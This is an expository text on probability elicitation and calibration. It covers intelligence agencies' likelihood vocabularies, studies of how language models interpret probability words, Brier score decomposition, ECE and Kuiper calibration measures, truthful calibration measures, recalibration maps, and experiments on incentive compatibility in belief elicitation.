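A form that asks only for low, medium or high confidence gives raters no reason to choose one step over another. It allows one rater to use "high" for anything above 60% and another to use it only above 95%. The UCL scheme therefore labels its levels with numbers or neutral terms and defines them by the marks attached to them. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* likewise avoids relying on "sure" and "very sure", because people understand them differently. A 1-to-10 confidence rating from an LLM judge has the same problem unless the instructions define the steps. An evaluator can count afterwards how often each rater's "high" was right, but this requires a long record for every rater and assumes that the rater keeps using the word in the same way.

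US intelligence agencies have had a related problem with "confidence levels", which are supposed to describe how good the basis for a judgment is, not how likely the judgment is to be true. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that confidence and likelihood get mixed up in practice. They cite the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report included a table of likelihood terms, but its key judgments used none of them. Readers could not tell whether "high confidence" meant something nearer 70% or 90%, so nobody could score the judgment.

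### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded to a few categories. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes/no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category, so that with three equal categories everything above 67% became 83.3%, and then recalculated the Brier scores question by question. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score. "Superforecasters" are forecasters who finished in the top 2% in one of the tournament's years.

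| Forecasters | Seven official ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. Their mean losses were 236% with three ranges and 562% with two, but these percentages overstate the damage. Superforecasters often had Brier scores close to zero, so a small absolute change was a large percentage change. For example, if someone forecasts 2% and the event does not happen, rounding the forecast to 16.7% makes the score about 70 times as large but adds less than 0.03 to it.

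The position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. The seven official ranges that US intelligence analysts use are narrow near 0% and 100%, and rounding to them reduced superforecasters' accuracy far less than rounding to seven equal ranges did. Among forecasters as a whole, moving the most extreme forecasts towards the middle of an equal range slightly improved the median Brier score, probably because many of those forecasts were overconfident. The effect of rounding also depends on who uses the forecast. Someone whose threshold for acting coincides with a boundary loses nothing, because the category still shows which side of the threshold the forecast was on.

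Everyone in the study gave a number first, so it did not test what happens when people forecast in categories from the start. The forecasters were also volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before a question closed.

### Probability words

The official ranges eventually resulted from a campaign by Sherman Kent, an early leader of the CIA's estimating office. In March 1951 the office reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

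Kent first listed eleven expressions and tried to attach odds to them, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. He then started from the numbers and settled on five grades, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). He reserved "possible" for cases in which analysts could give no odds, and did not want them ever to modify it. Colleagues whom he called "poets" resisted, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

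*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence (ODNI), now requires analysts who express likelihood in words to use these terms or a parallel set that includes "remote" and "probable". The directive is better known as ICD 203.

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
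| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Its bottom category would be of little use for rare harms because the directive has no term for probabilities below 1%.

An evaluator can score words that have fixed ranges, but applying the Brier score to each range's midpoint can reward an analyst for choosing the wrong term. According to the directive, an analyst who believes 43% should write "unlikely". But 43% is closer to 50%, the midpoint of "roughly even chance", than to 32.5%, the midpoint of "unlikely", so "roughly even chance" has the better expected score. A step scale with thresholds at the six boundaries between ranges avoids this. The analyst loses 1 − t for every boundary t above the chosen term if the event happens, and t for every boundary below it if the event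 doesn't happen. An analyst who chooses "likely" therefore loses 0.25 if the event happens and 1.25 if it doesn't. The term with the lowest expected loss is always the one whose range contains the analyst's belief.

Even when the writer is scored, readers may take a word to mean a different probability. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in Kent's time. The analysts' most common value for "probably" was 75%, and 90% of them answered within 10 points of it. Only 53% were that close to the most common answer for "possibly", and 49% for "serious possibility". The policy officers tended to give lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote for them.

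More recent readers also disagree about what these words mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured the overlap with the official range as a share of the total span of the two ranges, so an answer of 1–15% for "very unlikely" scores 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words, 39% when they also had a link to the full table, and 66% when the sentence gave the range in brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it. Readers' best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of 21 points) than for "likely" (13 points).

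The phrase that troubled Kent has a modern counterpart in "realistic possibility", which officially means 40–50% in British intelligence assessments. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports an online quiz with more than 5,000 self-selected participants, in which this phrase produced the widest spread of answers among 19 phrases.

### How language models read the same words

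*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 language models from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave the models eleven expressions of likelihood without any context and asked for the probability of each, from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression, and another ten times when also asked for a short explanation. The comparison figures for people came from a review of 20 earlier studies.

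On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other words higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though some people place the word near zero and others near 50. The models seemed to inflate "unlikely" and "improbable" more than "likely" and "probable", but only by about 2 points on average, and the difference was not significant when they also gave explanations.

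Asking for an explanation usually made a model's own answers more uniform but increased the differences between models. It also sometimes led GPT-5.4 nano to rate "impossible" at 50 or 90, and in several trials it led gpt-oss-20b to estimate how likely the text of the prompt was to occur instead of what the word meant.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. Over 150 trials per model, the average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama3-8B. A model that always answered 50 would have an average difference of about 25, and four of the smaller models did worse.

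If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than its readers assume, a patient told that side effects are unlikely will underestimate the risk. The evidence that models do this is indirect, because the main test covered how models interpret such words, not which words they choose for their own estimates. It also used a single prompt wording and presented the words in isolation, although context can matter a great deal. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they judged the statement it was attached to to be true. This effect was much larger in models than in people. When a model converts an expert's "likely" into a number, the result may therefore partly reflect the model's own judgment of the statement.

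Choosing words for given numbers is difficult for models too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of simulated probabilities for events such as floods and cancer and asked them to pick one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when they saw the same numbers again, but they did not reliably use stronger terms for higher probabilities, and the type of event alone could affect the result. Telling them the most likely value directly did not solve the problem. Six of the nine were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best models. When a system already has the number, a program can instead look up the term in a fixed table and print the number next to it.

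## Measuring and repairing calibration

A Brier score can be poor because the reports are miscalibrated, because they fail to separate the cases that turn out true from the rest, or because the questions are hard to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into one term for each cause.

### Murphy's decomposition

An evaluator groups the cases by report and counts how often the event occurred in each group. Then

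Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's report and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between a group's frequency and the base rate for all cases. Both averages weight each group by its share of the cases. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is the score of someone who reports the base rate every time.

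Suppose a forecaster makes 100 reports, and the event occurs in 40 of the cases.

| Report | Cases | Events | Frequency | Squared gap from report | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Miscalibration is 0.02, discrimination is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. If the forecaster had reported 0.6 instead of 0.8, miscalibration would have been zero and the score 0.20. That is the best score any pair of forecasts could get for these two groups, so the forecaster would have to sort the cases differently to get below it.

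By the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, the average score equals miscalibration plus uncertainty minus discrimination. In a group with report p and observed frequency f, the average score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term, averaged over the groups, is the miscalibration. The second term is the variance of outcomes within a group, so its average is the variance of all the outcomes (the uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (the discrimination).

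The decomposition also explains the scores of the three rain forecasters from earlier sections.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Cleo | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Waghmare and Ziegel explain that every proper score has a decomposition of this kind. For the log score, miscalibration is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the reports.

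The uncertainty term depends only on the cases, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If 1% of messages are harmful, a model that assigns 1% to every message scores 0.0099. That looks far better than Ben's 0.09, but the model does not distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

The formula is uninformative when every report is different, as when a model reports 0.7312 for one case and 0.7309 for the next. Each group then contains a single case, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1. Miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, and discrimination takes its highest possible value, however poor the reports are. Evaluators therefore have to pool similar reports, and their results depend on how they pool them.

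### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Evaluators usually pool reports by dividing the range from 0% to 100% into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average report. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal, and a point below it means that the reports in that bin were too high. Unless the evaluator adds the number of cases in each bin, a point based on five cases looks the same as one based on five thousand.

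Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the diagram in one number. If bin m contains n_m of the n cases, with average report p_m and observed frequency f_m, then

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |f_m − p_m|.

In the example with 100 reports, half of the cases have a gap of 0.2 and the other half have none, so the ECE is 0.10.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, helped make expected calibration error (ECE) the standard measure of calibration in machine learning. Using 15 bins, they found an ECE of 4–10% for most of the image and text classifiers they tested, and 16.5% for a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes. They binned each network's confidence in the class it chose. An evaluator checking probabilities of harm has to bin those probabilities instead, because they can be miscalibrated even when confidence in the chosen class is well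 calibrated.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Cleo's reports of 60% and 40% were each off by 30 points, so her ECE is 0.30 when the two reports have separate bins. If they share one bin, the average report is 45%, the observed frequency is 30% and the ECE falls to 0.15. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never overstates the true calibration error, given unlimited data. For one image classifier, a closely related measure gave an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

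Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps when a bin contains few cases. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 1,000 reports spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an expected ECE of about 0.03 with 10 bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias in a squared version of ECE disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases, and mentions a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), detecting a given amount of binned miscalibration with four times as many bins takes about twice as many cases.

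An ECE of 0.03 therefore means little without the number of bins and cases. Evaluators can at least simulate outcomes from the reported probabilities to see what ECE perfect calibration would have produced. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses isotonic regression, explained below, to choose the bins from the data rather than by hand, and uses the result for both the reliability diagram and the decomposition.

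### The Kuiper statistic

Another approach needs no bins at all. The evaluator sorts the cases from the lowest report to the highest and keeps a running total of outcome minus report, divided by the number of cases:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (outcome_j − report_j), summed over the first k cases.

If the reports are calibrated, the running total fluctuates around zero. It tends to fall over any range where the reports are too high. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, including the starting value of zero. It equals the largest net error over any unbroken stretch of the sorted list.

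Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend the Kuiper statistic over expected calibration error (ECE) because it has no bins that an analyst could adjust until the result looks good. They also show that perfectly calibrated reports produce an average Kuiper statistic of about 1.60σ in large samples, where σ = √(Σp(1 − p))/n, p is each reported probability and n is the number of reports. This average shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. ECE does not if the evaluator keeps adding bins to hold the number of cases per bin fixed. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses the Kuiper statistic instead of ECE for these reasons.

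In the example with 100 reports, σ is 0.04, so chance alone would give a Kuiper statistic of about 0.064. The running total falls by a net 0.10 over the reports of 0.8, so the statistic is at least 0.10. Perfectly calibrated reports would produce a value that high roughly 5% of the time. A direct test of the 0.8 group gives stronger evidence, since 30 or fewer events in 50 cases would occur only about 0.1% of the time if 0.8 were right. But this test assumes the evaluator chose the group before seeing the outcomes, whereas the Kuiper statistic allows for an error anywhere in the list.

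Both measures give little weight to errors that affect few cases. If reports are 50 percentage points too high for 1% of cases and correct for the rest, the errors add only 0.005 to either measure. Guo and colleagues suggest that high-risk applications may need a different measure, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. However, a bin with very few cases can distort this measure more easily than the other two.

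### How many cases a low probability needs

Checking the calibration of low probabilities takes far more data. Suppose a model gives each of 3,000 messages a 0.1% probability of being harmful, and none turns out to be harmful. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harmful messages would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, so an evaluator can just barely exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. When no harmful messages appear, the number of messages required is about three divided by the rate. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 messages, and excluding one above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one message turns out to be harmful, excluding a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 messages.

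Three thousand messages without an event don't show that 0.1% was the right probability to report, because they are also compatible with a rate of one in a million. Estimating a low rate to within about 20% of its value takes around 100 events. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, that means 100,000 cases that all received roughly the same reported probability. If only a tenth of a platform's messages are rated near 0.1%, the evaluator needs about a million messages in total.

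The calculation also assumes independent cases and correct labels. Three thousand variations on ten prompts contain much less information than 3,000 unrelated messages. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful messages, finding none in 3,000 excludes only rates above 1 in 500. If they wrongly label one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would appear to be about 2 in 1,000.

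### Why calibration error is not a proper score

Even with unlimited data, Ada and Ben would both have an ECE of zero, so Ben would gain nothing by reporting what he knows. With limited data, a forecaster can expect a lower calibration error by hiding information than by being honest.

If Ben's probabilities of 90% and 10% are exactly right, his honest reports over 200 days would still have an expected ECE of about 0.023 because of chance. If he copied Ada and reported 30% every day, his expected ECE would fall to about 0.017, because errors on the wetter and drier days would partly cancel. But his expected Brier score would rise from 0.09 to 0.21.

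Replacing every report with the average of all the reports never raises a forecaster's ECE, whatever the outcomes are. The replacement leaves the total of report minus outcome unchanged and puts every forecast in one bin. ECE adds up the absolute totals of the separate bins, and these can never sum to less than the absolute value of the overall total. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved that several smoother calibration measures have the same weakness.

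They also give an extreme example in which the true probabilities are all different and spread between one third and two thirds. If the evaluator groups only identical reports, honest reports have an ECE of at least one third, since each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Reporting 50% every time brings the expected ECE close to zero in a large sample, and even reporting 51% every time would give a lower ECE than honest reports.

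Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next report have another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-event blocks. In each block, the first event is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. The coin flips will usually not split exactly evenly, so the 50% reports will look slightly miscalibrated.

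A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the first event happens, the forecaster reports 50% again for the second event, which is certain not to happen. If it doesn't, the forecaster reports 50% for the third event, which is certain to happen. Either way, exactly one of the two 50% reports in the block comes true, so the calibration is perfect. But the strategic forecaster's average Brier score is worse, at 0.167 compared with 0.083 for the honest forecaster.

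### The search for a truthful measure

Haghtalab and colleagues checked standard calibration measures against three requirements. A measure is complete if the average error per case approaches zero as cases accumulate when the reported probabilities are correct, and sound if it does not when they are systematically wrong. It is truthful if honest reports give the lowest expected error. ECE and the other measures they examined were complete and sound, but forecasters making sequential predictions could lower their expected error by misreporting, sometimes by a wide margin. Under one commonly used measure, smooth calibration error, this is possible for almost any long series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

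The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete. Someone who correctly reports 50% for every coin flip scores 0.25 no matter how many flips there are. Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a compromise that averages smooth calibration error over randomly chosen subsets of the cases. A forecaster cannot know which past errors a subset will include, so compensating for them later achieves little. Honest reporting then scores within a constant factor of the best possible result, though another strategy may score better.

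The problem is easier when forecasters submit all their reports before learning any outcomes. For independent outcomes, Hartline and colleagues designed a measure under which forecasters can't do better by misreporting. For each threshold between 0 and 1, the evaluator divides the reports into those below it and the rest, adds up report minus outcome in each group, and squares each total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by the square of the number of cases, averaged over all thresholds.

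It works because the expected square for each group is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared total of report minus true probability, which is zero for honest reports. The second is the sum of p(1 − p) over the group's cases, where p is the true probability. Moving a case to the other group moves its p(1 − p) too, so the forecaster cannot reduce the total chance error. A squared version of ECE lacks this property because it divides by the number of cases in each bin, which forecasters can influence through their reports.

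This measure removes the advantage of lying about a batch, but it doesn't reward forecasters for distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. A forecaster who knew the exact average of the true probabilities in the batch could report it for every case and do as well as by reporting each probability honestly. An evaluator who wants informative reports still needs a proper score.

Hartline and colleagues' result does not extend to sequential prediction. In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful in that setting, even if the events are independent. Their example is a long run of fair coin flips followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. If every coin lands tails, which has a tiny chance of happening, an honest forecaster who gave each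 flip a 50% chance of heads looks badly calibrated. The forecaster can hide this by continuing to report 50% during the second run, because exactly half of all the events given a 50% chance will then have happened.

This illustration assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter. The general proof starts with a calibrated sequence and changes it one case at a time into a miscalibrated one. A complete and sound measure must eventually assign a higher expected error to the miscalibrated sequence, so at least one of the changes must increase the expected error. The proof then constructs a forecasting problem in which honesty requires that change after some rare series of outcomes, but the forecaster does better by not making it.

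The guaranteed gain from such a deviation can be extremely small, because the necessary history may almost never occur. Gokul and colleagues also constructed complete and sound measures under which honest reporting comes within a certain factor of the best result, and this factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of cases grows. Their proof therefore rules out only perfect truthfulness, but the incentives to misreport found in 2024 are large enough to matter in practice. Evaluators can avoid both problems by ranking forecasters with a proper score and using calibration measures only to find out what went wrong.

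### Recalibration maps

A recalibration map may fix miscalibration without any change to the forecaster or model. To fit one, the evaluator needs cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. The evaluator records the model's strength score for each case and whether the event occurred, then fits a function from scores to probabilities. Checking the result requires a separate set of cases. All three maps below depend on future cases resembling the ones used for fitting. A change in the base rate, for example, can make a good map wrong.

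Platt scaling and temperature scaling work with log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

**Platt scaling** multiplies a score z by a constant a, adds a constant b and treats the result as log-odds, so the new probability is 1/(1 + e^−(az+b)). The score can be any number that rises as the model's output favours a verdict more strongly. The evaluator chooses the a and b that give the best average log score on the fitting cases. The method assumes that the true log-odds rise in a straight line with the score. It needs relatively little data because it estimates only two constants.

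**Temperature scaling** has only one constant, the temperature T, and divides the log-odds of the model's original probability by it. The evaluator again chooses the constant that gives the best log score. With T = 2, a report of 90% becomes 75% and a report of 99% becomes about 91%. Temperatures below 1 make reports more extreme. Using the method assumes that the model is equally overconfident or underconfident in both directions. Scaling leaves 50% unchanged, so it cannot correct a model that overestimates harm across the board. For models with many possible answers, the same method divides every answer's score by T before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

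**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The evaluator sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and starts with each case as its own group, using its outcome, 0 or 1, as the estimate. Whenever a group's estimate is higher than the next group's, the evaluator merges the two and uses the average outcome of all their cases as the new estimate, repeating this until no estimate is higher than the one after it. If six cases have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the evaluator merges the second, third and fourth, and the final estimates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

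The maps give different results for the 100 reports at the start of this section.

| Map | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Platt scaling | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The reports of 0.8 were too high and those of 0.2 were correct, so a symmetric correction cannot fix the first without making the second wrong. Temperature scaling changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, which are both 10 points too high. But if the forecaster's verdict is whichever outcome it rates more likely, its confidence is now always 70%, and 70 of the 100 verdicts are right. A check that only compares confidence with accuracy would therefore show perfect calibration.

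Isotonic regression can follow almost any rising curve, but it needs more data and can fit chance patterns. It also tends to produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 at the ends of the curve, as in the six-case example. A single later exception to one of these makes the log score infinite. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested a popular classifier on 15 datasets and found its confidence risky on 6 of them before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. If the fitting cases include no events, isotonic regression maps every score to zero, and unmodified Platt scaling pushes every probability towards zero.

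### Why a map cannot improve the ranking

A strictly increasing map from scores to probabilities keeps every pair of cases in the same order. It therefore cannot change AUROC, a common measure of discrimination that gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) points out, but it never puts a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one.

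The same limit appears in Murphy's decomposition. Discrimination depends on how the reports divide the cases into groups, and a map that gives different scores different probabilities leaves those groups intact. A map that merges groups can only reduce discrimination, apart from chance effects in small samples. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compare recalibration methods using the fact that no map can improve discrimination. Any real improvement in a proper score must therefore come from better calibration, and any loss of discrimination counts against the method.

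Judging methods by calibration error alone can favor one that makes predictions worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that earlier researchers had recommended for its low calibration error. The method uses histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, and adjusts each class separately without making the probabilities sum to one. Across seven image classifiers on a ten-class task, it cut miscalibration by about 85%. But it also lost many useful distinctions between scores, so the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrong classifications rose from 4.9% to 11%. Smoothed isotonic regression, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one, slightly improved the Brier score and preserved discrimination.

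### Which map works best

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method they tried, worked best on most image tasks. It reduced the ECE of their worst-calibrated network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. But the best choice depends on the shape of the error. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company, and isotonic regression was best for four of them. Temperature scaling failed because the training method had pushed the scores into two clusters, a distortion that a single constant could not undo.

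The broadest comparison is CalArena, which covers nearly 2,000 combinations of models and datasets. For yes/no questions, Platt scaling applied to log-odds and two variants that fit slightly more flexible curves had the best average results. Smooth maps generally beat methods that sort scores into bins, even though the latter looked good on ECE. For older types of model on tabular data, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities, and several made them worse. Berta and colleagues did not test language models, so their rankings may not carry over to LLM judges.

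## When a proper score fails to produce honest reports

A strictly proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy for forecasters who want the highest expected score, understand how their reports affect it and cannot influence the outcome. People who dislike risk, contestants who want to finish first and advisers whose forecasts guide decisions can do better by misreporting, even under the Brier score.

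### Risk aversion

Suppose a forecaster earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier score and believes an event has an 80% chance. An honest report pays $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $84. A report of 74% pays about $93 or $45. The expected payment is 36 cents lower, but the two possible payments are closer together, so a risk-averse forecaster may prefer to report 74%.

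Economists model risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The table shows the best report under this payment scheme for a forecaster who values money by its square root and for a more cautious one who values it by its logarithm.

| Belief | Best report, square root | Best report, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 7% |
| 10% | 17% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
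| 80% | 74% | 70% |

The shift towards 50% is proportionally largest for rare events. By reporting 3.6% instead of 1%, the first forecaster gives up 12 cents if nothing happens and receives $7 instead of $2 if the event occurs. This calculation assumes that people judge the payment on its own. Someone who sees it as a small addition to their savings would misreport much less.

*ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's course notes on experimental economics, describes three remedies. The experimenter can keep the payments small, measure each person's attitude to risk and use it to infer their belief from their report, or pay in chances of winning a prize instead of in money.

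### Paying in lottery chances

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) developed the last of these remedies into a general method. The forecaster reports a probability, the outcome becomes known, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the Brier score is below that number, the forecaster wins a fixed prize. A forecaster who reports 80% therefore has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't.

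In this lottery, a person either wins the prize or gets nothing, so a risk-averse person has no middle payment to aim for. Anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should maximise their overall chance of winning. That chance is one minus the expected Brier score, so an honest report is best whatever their attitude to risk. The method also works with other proper scores that have a limited range.

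An earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had given reason to doubt that the binarized rule would work in practice, because people behaved less like risk-neutral decision makers when paid in lottery chances than when paid in money. But in Hossain and Okui's experiment, reports were closer to the known probabilities under the binarized rule than under the ordinary Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when different people used each rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, also found that lottery payments removed the effect of risk aversion.

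The binarized rule does not help if the forecaster has a hidden stake in the event. Suppose a homeowner gives a flood a 20% chance and would value the prize twice as much after a flood. The homeowner's best report is then 33%, because doubling the prize's value has the same effect as doubling the odds of a flood. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem without full knowledge of how the forecaster values money.

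### What happens when people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule leads people to tell the truth. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and were told the chance, from 20% to 80%, that the computer would select the red one. They then reported that chance, with an $8 prize at stake, and did this ten times. Because they had been told the chance, any other report counted as false.

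Each group had about 60 students, all of whom were told that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed only in what else they learned about the payment.

| Information about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
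| A verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15% of the students who saw the chances of winning reported truthfully in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who received no details. When the students with full information misreported a probability other than 50%, they shifted their reports towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme. Another group began without details but, after each round, saw the chances of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

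Danz and colleagues found no sign that risk aversion was responsible. The incentives may make honest reporting look unattractive. Suppose someone knows that red has an 80% chance but reports 70%. Their chance of winning rises from 36% to 51% after a blue draw and falls only from 96% to 91% after a red draw. Their overall chance falls by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. One student wrote that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. From the differences between groups, Danz and colleagues attributed about 38% of the false reports to the task itself, 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances and 37% to other features of the incentives.

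Another experiment left out the forecasting question. The 162 participants saw eleven pairs of winning chances, were told that the first number in the pair they picked would count with a probability of 20% or 30%, and then picked one. Most missed the pair with the best overall chance of winning, usually by choosing one with more equal numbers.

The bias can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, asking 142 students how likely they were to have come first in an arithmetic contest. When students were not given details of the payment, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women who performed equally well. When students were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the middle.

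The problem also arose when the researchers paid people with the ordinary Brier rule instead of lottery payments. Giving them details of the incentives raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the stated chance was not 50%. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

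### Incentives or the screen?

A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. It could not show whether the effect would appear in another laboratory, because it used the same participants' answers.

In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel used data from Ohio State University, where people answered alone and in pairs that had to agree on a report through a chat window. The chats showed the researchers what people believed and whether they planned to report something else. When 12 of the 20 marbles in a jar were red, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly reported 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payment details. For a fair coin, the corresponding figures were 84.8% and 93.7%.

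Few pairs showed signs of deliberate misreporting, although the count depends on how strictly one reads the chats. Healy and Kagel's slides list 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule as departing from a belief they had stated. Healy's notes, updated in March 2026, list only one. Several pairs experimented with the payoff calculator when they had no idea of the answer, for example on a question about the capital of Australia.

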